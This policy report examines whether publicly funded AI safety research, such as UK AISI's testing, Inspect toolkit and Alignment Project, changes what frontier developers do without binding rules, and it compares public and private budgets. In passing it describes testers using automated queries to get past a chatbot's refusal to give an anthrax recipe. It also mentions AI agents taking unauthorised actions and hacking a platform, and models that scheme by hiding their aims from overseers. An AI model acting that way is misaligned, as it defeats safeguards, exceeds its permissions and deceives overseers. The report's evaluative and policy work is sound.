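# Can public safety research influence private AI developers without binding adoption rules?

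## The question, and how research reaches a developer

Public safety research is research, funded wholly or partly by taxpayers, on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and how to reduce them. Private companies build the most capable of these systems. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In most places, these companies decide for themselves which tests to run, which safeguards to install and whose research to use.

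In February 2025 a research body of the UK government, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a paper proposing core principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, the parts of an AI system meant to stop people using it for, say, a cyberattack. A developer can adopt the principles if it thinks they are better than its own procedure, or ignore them if it finds them inconvenient, because no law requires companies to follow them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute sets out the practices it considers most urgent and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", though it hopes that agreed practice could later inform formal technical standards.

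The question is whether public research can change what frontier developers do without a binding adoption rule. Such a rule is a legal duty to use a given safety method or reach a given safety standard, with a penalty for failure. The relevant change is uptake, meaning a developer's use of a research result in how it trains, tests, releases or monitors its systems.

### Who pays, and what the money buys

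The UK and US governments run institutes that employ their own researchers and test AI models, and Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express.

Grant agencies fund outside researchers, mostly in universities. The US National Science Foundation is a large one, although much of its support goes to AI research in general. For example, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new centre that will widen researchers' access to computing power but has no special focus on safety.

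A third source is the shared fund, which combines public money with contributions from companies and charities. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend, works through a coalition of partners. AISI announced the programme's first 60 projects in February 2026. AISI therefore both conducts research and funds it, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn against overstretching its technical staff and give becoming a research funder as an example of what to avoid.

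UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park, and it was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests leading models before and after release, briefs the UK and allied governments, and studies both risks and remedies. AISI lists cyber misuse, the strength of safeguards, alignment, and "control" among its research areas. Control means overseeing a system that may not behave as intended. AISI is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

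It is less clear how much developers show AISI. AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but The Indian Express reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies explain their safety decisions but keep training details private. In that case, the institute is better placed to influence how a developer tests and guards a finished model than how it trains one.

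The American counterpart is CAISI, a testing centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that it would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches the wording of an executive order from that September, which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

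The centre has relied on voluntary cooperation under all of these names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and evaluating "demonstrable risks" such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity. The centre is also meant to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and UK AISI's account of its own work includes no similar task. In October 2026 the administration was reportedly planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

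### Five routes from research to developer

A result can reach a developer through published methods, shared software, direct testing under an agreement, people who change jobs, and evidence that lawmakers use.

Publication is the simplest route. A developer's staff read a paper, try the method on their own models and, if it works, write it into their procedures. Several UK AISI papers are close to templates. In November 2024 the institute showed how to write the part of a safety case that argues a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other papers report how well a remedy works. In October 2026 AISI assessed the filtering of training data as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify. Filtering proved effective and selective, but it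 might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training that a later user can do. However, the institute keeps a good deal of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Indian Express.

Shared software saves developers from having to turn a paper into working code. UK AISI's main contribution is Inspect, a free toolkit released publicly in spring 2024. Researchers use it to set up repeatable, multi-step tests, score a model's answers, compare models and keep detailed logs. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made tests. In June 2026 the institute added an Engineering Playbook, which covers the surrounding infrastructure, such as safe places to run untrusted code and ways to audit calls to a model.

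Most of the users AISI names in its announcement of the Playbook are other testers. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR, another independent evaluator, has built its testing platform on Inspect. The list also includes government institutions, but no frontier developers. Inspect can still affect a developer when an outside evaluator uses it to examine that developer's model, but this influence is less direct than the phrase "shared software" suggests.

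In direct testing, researchers run evaluations on a particular model to test what it can do or how well its safeguards work. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes one common type, which checks whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as by helping someone develop a biological weapon. Under an agreement, the developer hands over the model, often before release and frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed. The researchers try to draw out dangerous behaviour and report what they find to the developer, which then decides what to do about it.

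CAISI made new agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the intended effect as "voluntary product improvements".

The report in The Indian Express describes a session at UK AISI in which four researchers asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team's leader, Xander Davies, said that the companies receive the results, try to fix the fault and report back.

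Some tests measure what a model can do rather than find a fault to repair. In late 2026 UK AISI gave two OpenAI models a simulated company network to break into, a test that had taken five months to design, build and secure. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and the usual safeguards were off. After a result like this, the developer still has to judge whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or release it as planned.

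This route also depends on continued permission. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take that access for granted.

People who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how much effort a method takes in practice. The best-documented moves are from companies into government. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at AI companies. Such recruits help a public institute choose problems that developers actually have. But for research to reach a developer this way, someone has to move from government to a company. Pay makes such moves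 fairly likely, because many of the institute's staff turned down far larger salaries in industry to work there. Some of them called the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they saw it as temporary.

Research can also reach developers indirectly, through politics, which is the last route. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before a committee of lawmakers and cited UK AISI's view that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though the institute is not certain of this (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The institute's directors had set out their assessment in a letter to him (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham then proposed, among other safeguards, that developers be transparent about risks and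 report incidents (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

Evidence of this sort may lead to a law that developers must follow. It may also influence a company earlier, if the company changes its conduct because it expects a law. In this case, the first product was to be a set of voluntary standards. The letter promised drafts within weeks, on matters such as monitoring frontier models, according to Inc. Russia.

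Two terms from economics help explain why a developer that receives a result by any of these routes might or might not use it. Spillover is the part of a result's benefit that goes to people who did not pay for the research. If a public institute publishes a better way to detect misuse, a developer that contributed nothing can apply it, and so can all its rivals.

A safety tax is what a developer gives up in money, time or performance to make a system safer. For example, a filter that screens every request for signs of misuse uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless ones.

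### Four levels of influence

UK AISI says it works with developers and others "to affect how AI is developed". That aim could cover anything from an engineer reading a paper to a company redesigning a model, so judging claims of influence requires a scale.

| Level | What is true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The developer knows of the result | A joint project, or a test report sent to the company |
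| Declared use | The developer says that it uses the result | A statement in the company's safety documents |
| Changed system | A trained or released system changes | Tests of the system before and after |
| Counterfactual change | The change would not have happened otherwise | Evidence of what the company would have done without the result |

Suppose a public institute finds a string of text that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Once the institute has sent the company its report, the company is aware of the finding. If the company announces that it is using the finding to strengthen its defences, that is declared use. Outsiders can test whether the system has changed by repeating the attack and trying close variants, because a patch may block only that exact string. To establish counterfactual change, someone would have to show that the company's own safety team was not about to find and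 fix the same flaw.

Davies said of the companies, "They actually strengthen their system with us." This is testimony that the companies changed their systems, and it comes from the tester, who is well placed to know but also has an interest in saying so. It does not show whether the companies would have made the same changes without the tester.

The levels do not always occur in order. A company can change a system because of a public finding and never mention it, for commercial or security reasons. It can also adopt a better test, find that its model passes, and release the model exactly as planned. This is uptake because the company has changed how it tests, even though no system has changed. Declared use is the easiest level to observe from outside and the easiest to overstate. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker notes that Anthropic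 and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 that they had worked voluntarily with UK AISI and CAISI on their safeguards. Such reports establish awareness and are a reason to look for the higher levels.

### Promises, disclosure and compliance

Developers can have obligations even without a binding adoption rule. The loosest is a voluntary commitment, a company's public promise about safety that no law enforces. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts sixteen companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a test shows danger.

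A disclosure mandate legally requires developers to publish or report what they do about safety, without requiring them to do any particular thing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Ziosi (2026) discusses in *Trust but Verify*, is largely a disclosure mandate. It requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk but does not prescribe the tests.

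A compliance mandate is a legal duty to meet a safety requirement, with a regulator or auditor to check. Most binding adoption rules take this form. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks or face fines. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* contrasts the Act with a voluntary federal process in the US. Some mandates contain a state-of-the-art clause, which requires developers to use the best methods currently known. The duty then changes as research advances, and the legislature doesn't have to name each new method.

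The middle category matters most for the question. A law might, for example, require every frontier developer to publish how it tests its safeguards. A company that has ignored UK AISI's principles could comply by truthfully describing its own procedure. It would risk a penalty for publishing nothing or for making a false statement, but not for its choice of method. Such a law would not require developers to adopt the principles, but customers, investors and legislators could see which developers follow them and ask the others why they do not.

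## The main views on whether research alone is enough

There are four main views. The first is that companies will use good safety research because it helps them sell their products. The second is that they will use it if they have to show the public what they do about safety. The third is that only a binding rule will work. The fourth is the worry that public research can backfire, either by paying for work that rich companies would have done anyway or by making AI systems more capable. Some people combine two of these views.

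### Companies will use research that helps them sell

UK ministers make this argument most openly. OpenAI and Microsoft joined the backers of the Alignment Project in February 2026. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said alignment research would tackle it. He meant the use of AI by the public and businesses, not developers' use of research, but the two are connected. If customers hold back because they do not trust a system to do what they ask, a developer that solves this problem will sell more, so it will want any method that helps.

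The fund's design reflects the same reasoning. Besides grants and computing time, it offers venture capital from private investors for "commercial alignment solutions", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Those investors will profit only if somebody buys the solutions.

OpenAI gave a different reason for contributing. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research there, said that no organisation would solve the hardest problems alone and that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". On this view, public research is useful because a company's own researchers may share the same blind spots. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which backed the fund from the start, said there was an urgent need to better understand how AI systems work. A company that pays for research has some reason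 to read the results, but neither statement includes a promise to use them.

The UK's AI Security Institute makes a related case for outside testing. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes independent evaluations as a way to verify companies' claims about their models, and as "a critical part of incentivising best efforts at improving safety". The institute also thinks the science is too young for such tests to certify that a system is safe. A developer can therefore show customers a second opinion, but not a guarantee of safety.

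Scientists from several countries have argued that competitors have some common interest in safety methods, because no company or country gains when an AI system, even a rival's, causes an accident or helps a criminal. They made this argument in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of the problems they thought most in need of research.

*Why AI safety should be for profit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more bluntly that ethics rarely moves companies but money does. Lawsuits, regulatory fines, nervous investors and the need to keep good staff make unsafe products expensive. The post compares AI safety with cybersecurity, which grew into a large industry as breaches became costly. However, lawsuits and fines exist only because of law, so this argument already assumes some legal pressure.

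Customers can also reward only the kinds of safety they notice. In *ceselder's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, ceselder partly accepts that alignment is commercially useful, since nobody wants a product that leaks personal data or cheats on a software test. But ceselder doubts that profit will support research on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) or on preventing scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers. A model that schemed well would look reliable to its customers.

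In late July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions. It found no real-world harm. Narayan defended the voluntary system afterwards but declined to rule out a law on testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

### Companies will use research if they have to show what they do

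In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues want Congress to require some kinds of disclosure by law. Their main concern is that companies are using AI to automate their own research, which could speed up progress with little warning. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

Much of the best information about AI development and its risks stays inside the companies. Fist and colleagues would like them to publish more of it, including how far they have automated their research, how they manage the risks and what has gone wrong. They expect this to help outside scientists do better work on alignment and security. By this argument, a public researcher who knows which safeguards have recently failed can work on a problem that developers actually have, and is more likely to produce something they will use.

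Fist and colleagues would leave much of this disclosure voluntary. They want employees to press companies to publish in as much detail as they used to, noting that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020. They would limit new transparency law to four subjects: how companies manage the risks of automated research, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave.

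They set these limits because they are uncertain how severe the risks will be. They look for measures that impose little burden if the danger proves unlikely, do not put cautious developers at a disadvantage, and do not create a regulator whose powers someone could misuse. A requirement to publish meets these conditions better than a requirement to install a particular safeguard, because a developer that already manages its risks well only has to describe what it does.

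Disclosure also has broad political support. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that disclosure, transparency and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This could mean that the measures are sensible, or that they require little of the companies.

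Publishing a weak safety plan does not make it stronger unless its readers can impose consequences on the company for the weakness. Fist and colleagues do not claim disclosure would always be enough. If automated research became likely to pose severe risks, they would want the government to give companies incentives to move resources out of the most dangerous work. They see disclosure partly as preparation for that decision.

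### Only a binding rule will work

The case for binding rules rests on two claims about incentives. The first is that developers do not bear most of the harm their systems might do to others, so they will spend less on preventing it than the public would want. The second is that a developer that wants to spend more may lose business to a rival that spends less.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, list the misalignment between developers' incentives and the public interest among the assumptions behind their proposals for regulation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) focuses on the danger from competition between developers. It describes a possible "race to the bottom" and quotes OpenAI's worry, in its Charter, about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".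 The paper's proposed remedies include joint safety research by the companies, so someone can accept that competition threatens safety without concluding that the law must prescribe safety methods.

A race can also weaken the research itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by Carlsmith, which compares the capability of the most advanced systems with the highest level of capability that researchers know how to make safe. Safety researchers can use AI systems in their own work, but if a race makes more capable systems arrive twice as quickly, they have half as long to use each generation. Fierce competition also draws people and AI systems away from safety work. A larger public budget could replace some of that lost labour, but it could not give researchers more time with each generation.

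*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the most pessimistic view. ("P doom" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The post states, "Safety research without regulation is optional." If researchers show that a new safeguard is necessary, cautious developers install it and slow down, while reckless ones carry on as before. Investors then favour the faster companies, whose better models help to build even better ones, so the leading company is more likely to be a reckless one. On this argument, when government is weak, strong safety research is more dangerous than weak safety research.

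The author admits that caution may not slow a company down very much, which would weaken this argument. The author also concedes that the top developers have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, which counts against the argument so far. The argument also depends on new safeguards being expensive. If public research can make a safeguard cheap, a cautious developer gives up little by installing it.

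People who want binding rules disagree about what the rules should require. Schuett and colleagues distinguish high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, from specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules over time. They think many safety practices are still too new for detailed rules, and that developers are better placed than regulators to improve those practices.

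If regulation sets specific rules, a protocol from a public institute could become a legal requirement. If it sets principles, each developer chooses its own method, and research helps the regulator judge whether that method is good enough. The regulator therefore needs staff who understand the research, and Schuett and colleagues want governments to build that expertise urgently.

Others put compulsory testing first. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for new legal powers to replace the UK's voluntary approach. In July 2026 the institute, which studies data and AI, wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to hand over models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when models cause harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute praised UK AISI's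 technical skill but thought AISI's work had too little connection with regulation. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint similarly questioned the point of monitoring a dangerous technology without the power to stop it.

US Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November 2026 that the government should have to review powerful models before release, as his American AI Security Act would require. According to MeriTalk, he said that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Even a company that wants to test for every danger cannot do so if some of the most important information about weapons is secret.

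Compulsory testing would guarantee public researchers access to a model, but it would not by itself make the developer act on their findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal addresses this gap by giving the regulator power over release.

### Public research can subsidise companies or speed up capability

Suppose a public institute publishes a better way of detecting misuse just as a company is about to pay for one. The company saves the money and taxpayers pay instead. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this problem for charities, but the reasoning applies equally to taxes. Commercial incentives largely determine how much a company will spend on safety, so total safety work hardly rises if outsiders fund something the company would have produced a couple of months later.

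This is a problem for the ministers' argument. The more commercially attractive a piece of research is, the more likely a company would have paid for it anyway. A public result could therefore reach a released system quickly without changing what the company would have done. But spillover can benefit developers that would never have done the work themselves.

The same post also argues that visible accidents make companies and governments take risks more seriously. The author thinks this happened after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Research that prevents small accidents could therefore also prevent the stronger response that would have followed them. The author presents this as a simplified model and exempts some research from it, such as ambitious approaches to alignment and methods for checking whether countries are obeying a treaty.

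The worry that safety research might speed up capability is older. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the AI field to an imaginary world where oil companies and environmental campaigners belong to one friendly community. It points out that some of the largest safety teams were inside the companies building the most capable systems.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far safety and capability overlap. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress. The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks, or standard tests, of knowledge and reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation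 in scores, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score.

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

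| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
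| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a developer could improve its results on them by training a larger model, without doing any separate work on safety. This matters because, as the negative figures indicate, the same larger model would probably know more about biological weapons.

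The formula behind a score can matter as much as what it is meant to measure. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had only a 20.1% correlation. This is because the Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error. If *p* is the share of correct answers at a given level of confidence, this term is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks towards zero as a model gets nearly everything right. A more accurate model can therefore earn a better Brier score even if it is no better calibrated.

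Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing. Readers tend to assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants. The last cause applies directly to public funders, though the study does not measure how often it happens.

A high correlation suggests that a property will improve as models grow, so a public funder gets less for its money by working on it. This applies even to properties that people need, such as truthfulness. *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a short summary of the study, advises researchers to concentrate on "safety problems that aren’t solved with scale".

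Later work has made the critique harder to apply. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether they are unsafe. The official R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with a general knowledge test. The correlation was only 0.16 when Wang and colleagues counted just how often a model recognised harmless records as harmless. Whether the benchmark appears to measure capability or something else can therefore depend on how it is scored.

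The 0.16 figure also depended on the number of models, and had been 0.85 on the first nine. The official score had another weakness, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

There is also evidence that safety research can achieve something that making models more capable does not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than general improvements alone would predict. This weakens the claim that all safety research is just capability research, but it doesn't show which projects a government should fund.

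*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes turning the critique into a funding rule, under which a fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stayed below a fixed ceiling. This would be difficult in practice because Ren and colleagues calculated their correlations from the scores of finished models, and a new research proposal has no scores. The fund could instead look at the benchmark that a project is meant to improve, but the R-Judge results show how much the measured correlation would then depend on the scoring formula and the choice of models.

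### Five points of disagreement

The disagreement comes down to five points.

1. Whether public budgets are too small to matter. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI called alignment "under-resourced" when the Alignment Project began. The government later promised a second round for summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. If companies cut their own spending whenever outsiders help, a small fund adds almost nothing. It could add more if it paid for problems that companies neglect.

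2. Whether lower cost brings use. The commercial argument implies that developers will install a safeguard once its safety tax is low enough. Those who fear a race reply that even a small cost is a handicap when rivals do not pay it. A free safeguard might also go unused if it protects against a danger that customers cannot see.

3. What the record of uptake shows. Repaired faults alone do not establish counterfactual change. The most useful cases are those in which a developer accepted a real cost to use a public result that it was unlikely to have produced itself.

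4. Whether promises survive pressure. The UK's voluntary system works only while companies keep sharing their models and following their own safety frameworks, including when this delays a valuable release.

5. Whether legal links work without freezing methods in place. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles cost more to enforce and leave developers less certain of their duties. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, wants the law to set the required outcome and let licensed private verifiers compete to develop the tests. Verifiers might then compete by being lenient, so the government would need to be able to withdraw their licences, and to notice when it should.

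## Public research budgets and private AI investment

Public budgets for AI safety are much smaller than private investment in AI. CAISI, the American testing centre, has about $10 million a year, while four American technology firms planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Researchers do not have to outspend a company to produce a method it could use, so this gap does not by itself mean that public research is too small to matter.

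### What governments spend

UK AISI's regular budget is about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article gives no period for the new money. If the institute spent it all in one year, its budget for that year would nearly triple. Spread evenly over three years, the money would raise the annual budget by about 60%, to £106 million.

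Press reports have also given totals of £240 million and £360 million for the institute. The two differ by exactly £120 million, so the larger is probably the smaller plus the October money. Neither total looks like an annual budget. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years, which suggests a multi-year settlement.

*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* (Reid, 2026) calls UK AISI the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating the most advanced models. The article gives the October sums in euros, but its dollar conversion matches the pound figures in The Straits Times. The package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, £130 million for finding and fixing weaknesses in the country's cyber defences, and £23 million for an institute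 to study AI's economic effects. The Sovereign AI Fund, which supports British AI businesses, received the same increase as UK AISI.

American spending is larger, but most of it has other purposes. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts federal spending on non-defence AI research and development at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. That is about a fifth of the $16 billion that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended for that year. In 2021 the commission called for this spending to double every year, reaching $32 billion in fiscal 2026.

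| Programme | Public money | Year or period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, regular budget | About £66 million a year | Before the October 2026 increase | Testing models, research on risks and remedies |
| UK AISI, extra money | £120 million | Announced October 2026, period not stated | The same |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Announced October 2026, period not stated | Using AI to detect and track biological threats |
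| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and other private money | Available in February 2026, for about 60 projects | Research on making AI systems behave as intended |
| CAISI | About $10 million a year | Annual | Testing models, voluntary standards |
| US non-defence AI research | About $3.3 billion | Fiscal 2025 | AI research of all kinds |

The rows mix annual budgets with one-off sums, and the last row covers a whole field, so their total would be meaningless.

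### What the ratios leave out

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, planned a combined $725 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, 77% more than they spent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Amazon now expects to spend about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026), and Alphabet between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026).

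CAISI's budget is $1 for every $72,500 of the $725 billion. UK AISI's £66 million, or about $88 million, is roughly $1 for every $8,200. The October money would raise the British figure to about $1 for every $2,900 if the institute spent it in one year, or $1 for every $5,100 if it spent it over three.

These ratios compare different kinds of spending. Capital spending buys chips, buildings and power equipment, which stay in use for years and mostly serve ordinary customers. Amazon's total also includes warehouses. A research institute spends mainly on people and computing time, which it has to pay for again each year.

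The four firms also do not represent frontier developers well. They do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which both rent computing power from large cloud companies. Much of the $725 billion will therefore pay for machines that other companies use to train models, and none of it is a budget for deciding how those models should behave.

CSIS reports that private investment in AI in the US exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The $3.3 billion of federal research money in fiscal 2025 is about $1 for every $33 of that investment. This ratio is about 2,000 times more favourable to public research than CAISI's, but it's no more informative about safety, because most of the $3.3 billion pays for research on other topics.

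The ratios also do not account for spillover. The Alignment Project's £27 million, divided among 60 projects, averages £450,000 each, and a project costs the same however many companies use its method. Each company still has to adapt the method to its own models and test it, which may cost more than the original research. But a public funder does not have to pay for that work or increase its grants every time a company builds another data centre.

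The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* points out that much early AI development took place in university laboratories funded mainly by the federal government. Their work formed the foundation for modern machine learning and later attracted large private investments. This precedent shows that small public budgets can matter, but companies had an obvious commercial reason to use that research, so safety results may not spread as easily.

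Testing doesn't have the same advantage as published methods. Testing one model gives little information about the next, so a public institute has to repeat much of the work as companies release new models. Old tests also become too easy for better models, as UK AISI's simulated company network did when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it. The institute then needs a harder test to keep measuring the best models. Its costs rise as private investment speeds up progress, even if much more slowly than the investment itself.

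### Comparing safety research with safety research

A fairer comparison would be between public spending and developers' spending on safety research. Both figures are hard to find, but public spending is better documented.

The Federation of American Scientists estimated how much of the US National Science Foundation's AI funding went to "trustworthy AI" in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. It counted research on robustness and safety, interpretability, fairness, and privacy. The estimate covers the foundation's computer science directorate, its main funder of AI research.

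The analysts searched the foundation's public database for words such as "machine learning" and found about 1,000 grants a year. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and sorted all 500 by hand. They set aside grants unrelated to AI and classified the rest either under one of the four trustworthy AI categories or as work on making AI more capable or applying it to other fields.

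| Main subject of the grant | Share of the directorate's AI funding, fiscal 2018–2022 |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% |
| Interpretability | About 2% |
| Fairness | About 2% |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |
| All trustworthy AI | Usually about 10–15% a year |

The overall share showed no clear trend, even though official strategies increasingly stressed trustworthiness. Including grants for which trustworthiness was only a secondary aim raises the five-year share to about 18%.

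The analysts urge caution about these numbers because many grants were hard to classify. The samples were also small. Each year's 100 grants included many unrelated to AI, so a category with a 2% share could depend on only one or two grants. The five-year total is more reliable than the figures for any single year.

At the time, the foundation was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research. If the directorate's shares applied to the whole sum, research on trustworthy AI received between $80 million and $120 million a year, including about $48 million for robustness and safety. Only about $20 million a year came from programmes that focused on trustworthiness. Most of the rest would have reached researchers through general programmes, where safety proposals compete with proposals on other topics.

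The foundation probably spent even less than $48 million on problems that concern frontier developers today. The category covered any work that made AI systems more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. One of the analysts' examples is a project to stop image-recognition systems from learning accidental patterns in their training data. The study also covers spending only up to September 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. The Federation recommended that the foundation pay more attention to techniques for large models such as GPT-4, partly because companies may have too little reason to do some of this research themselves.

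The figures for developers are much less reliable, because frontier developers do not publish safety budgets that outsiders can check. It also isn't obvious what such a budget should include. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user did not want, but also makes it a better product, so a company could count all of the cost as safety spending or none of it. Ren and colleagues found a similar overlap when they compared safety benchmarks with capability.

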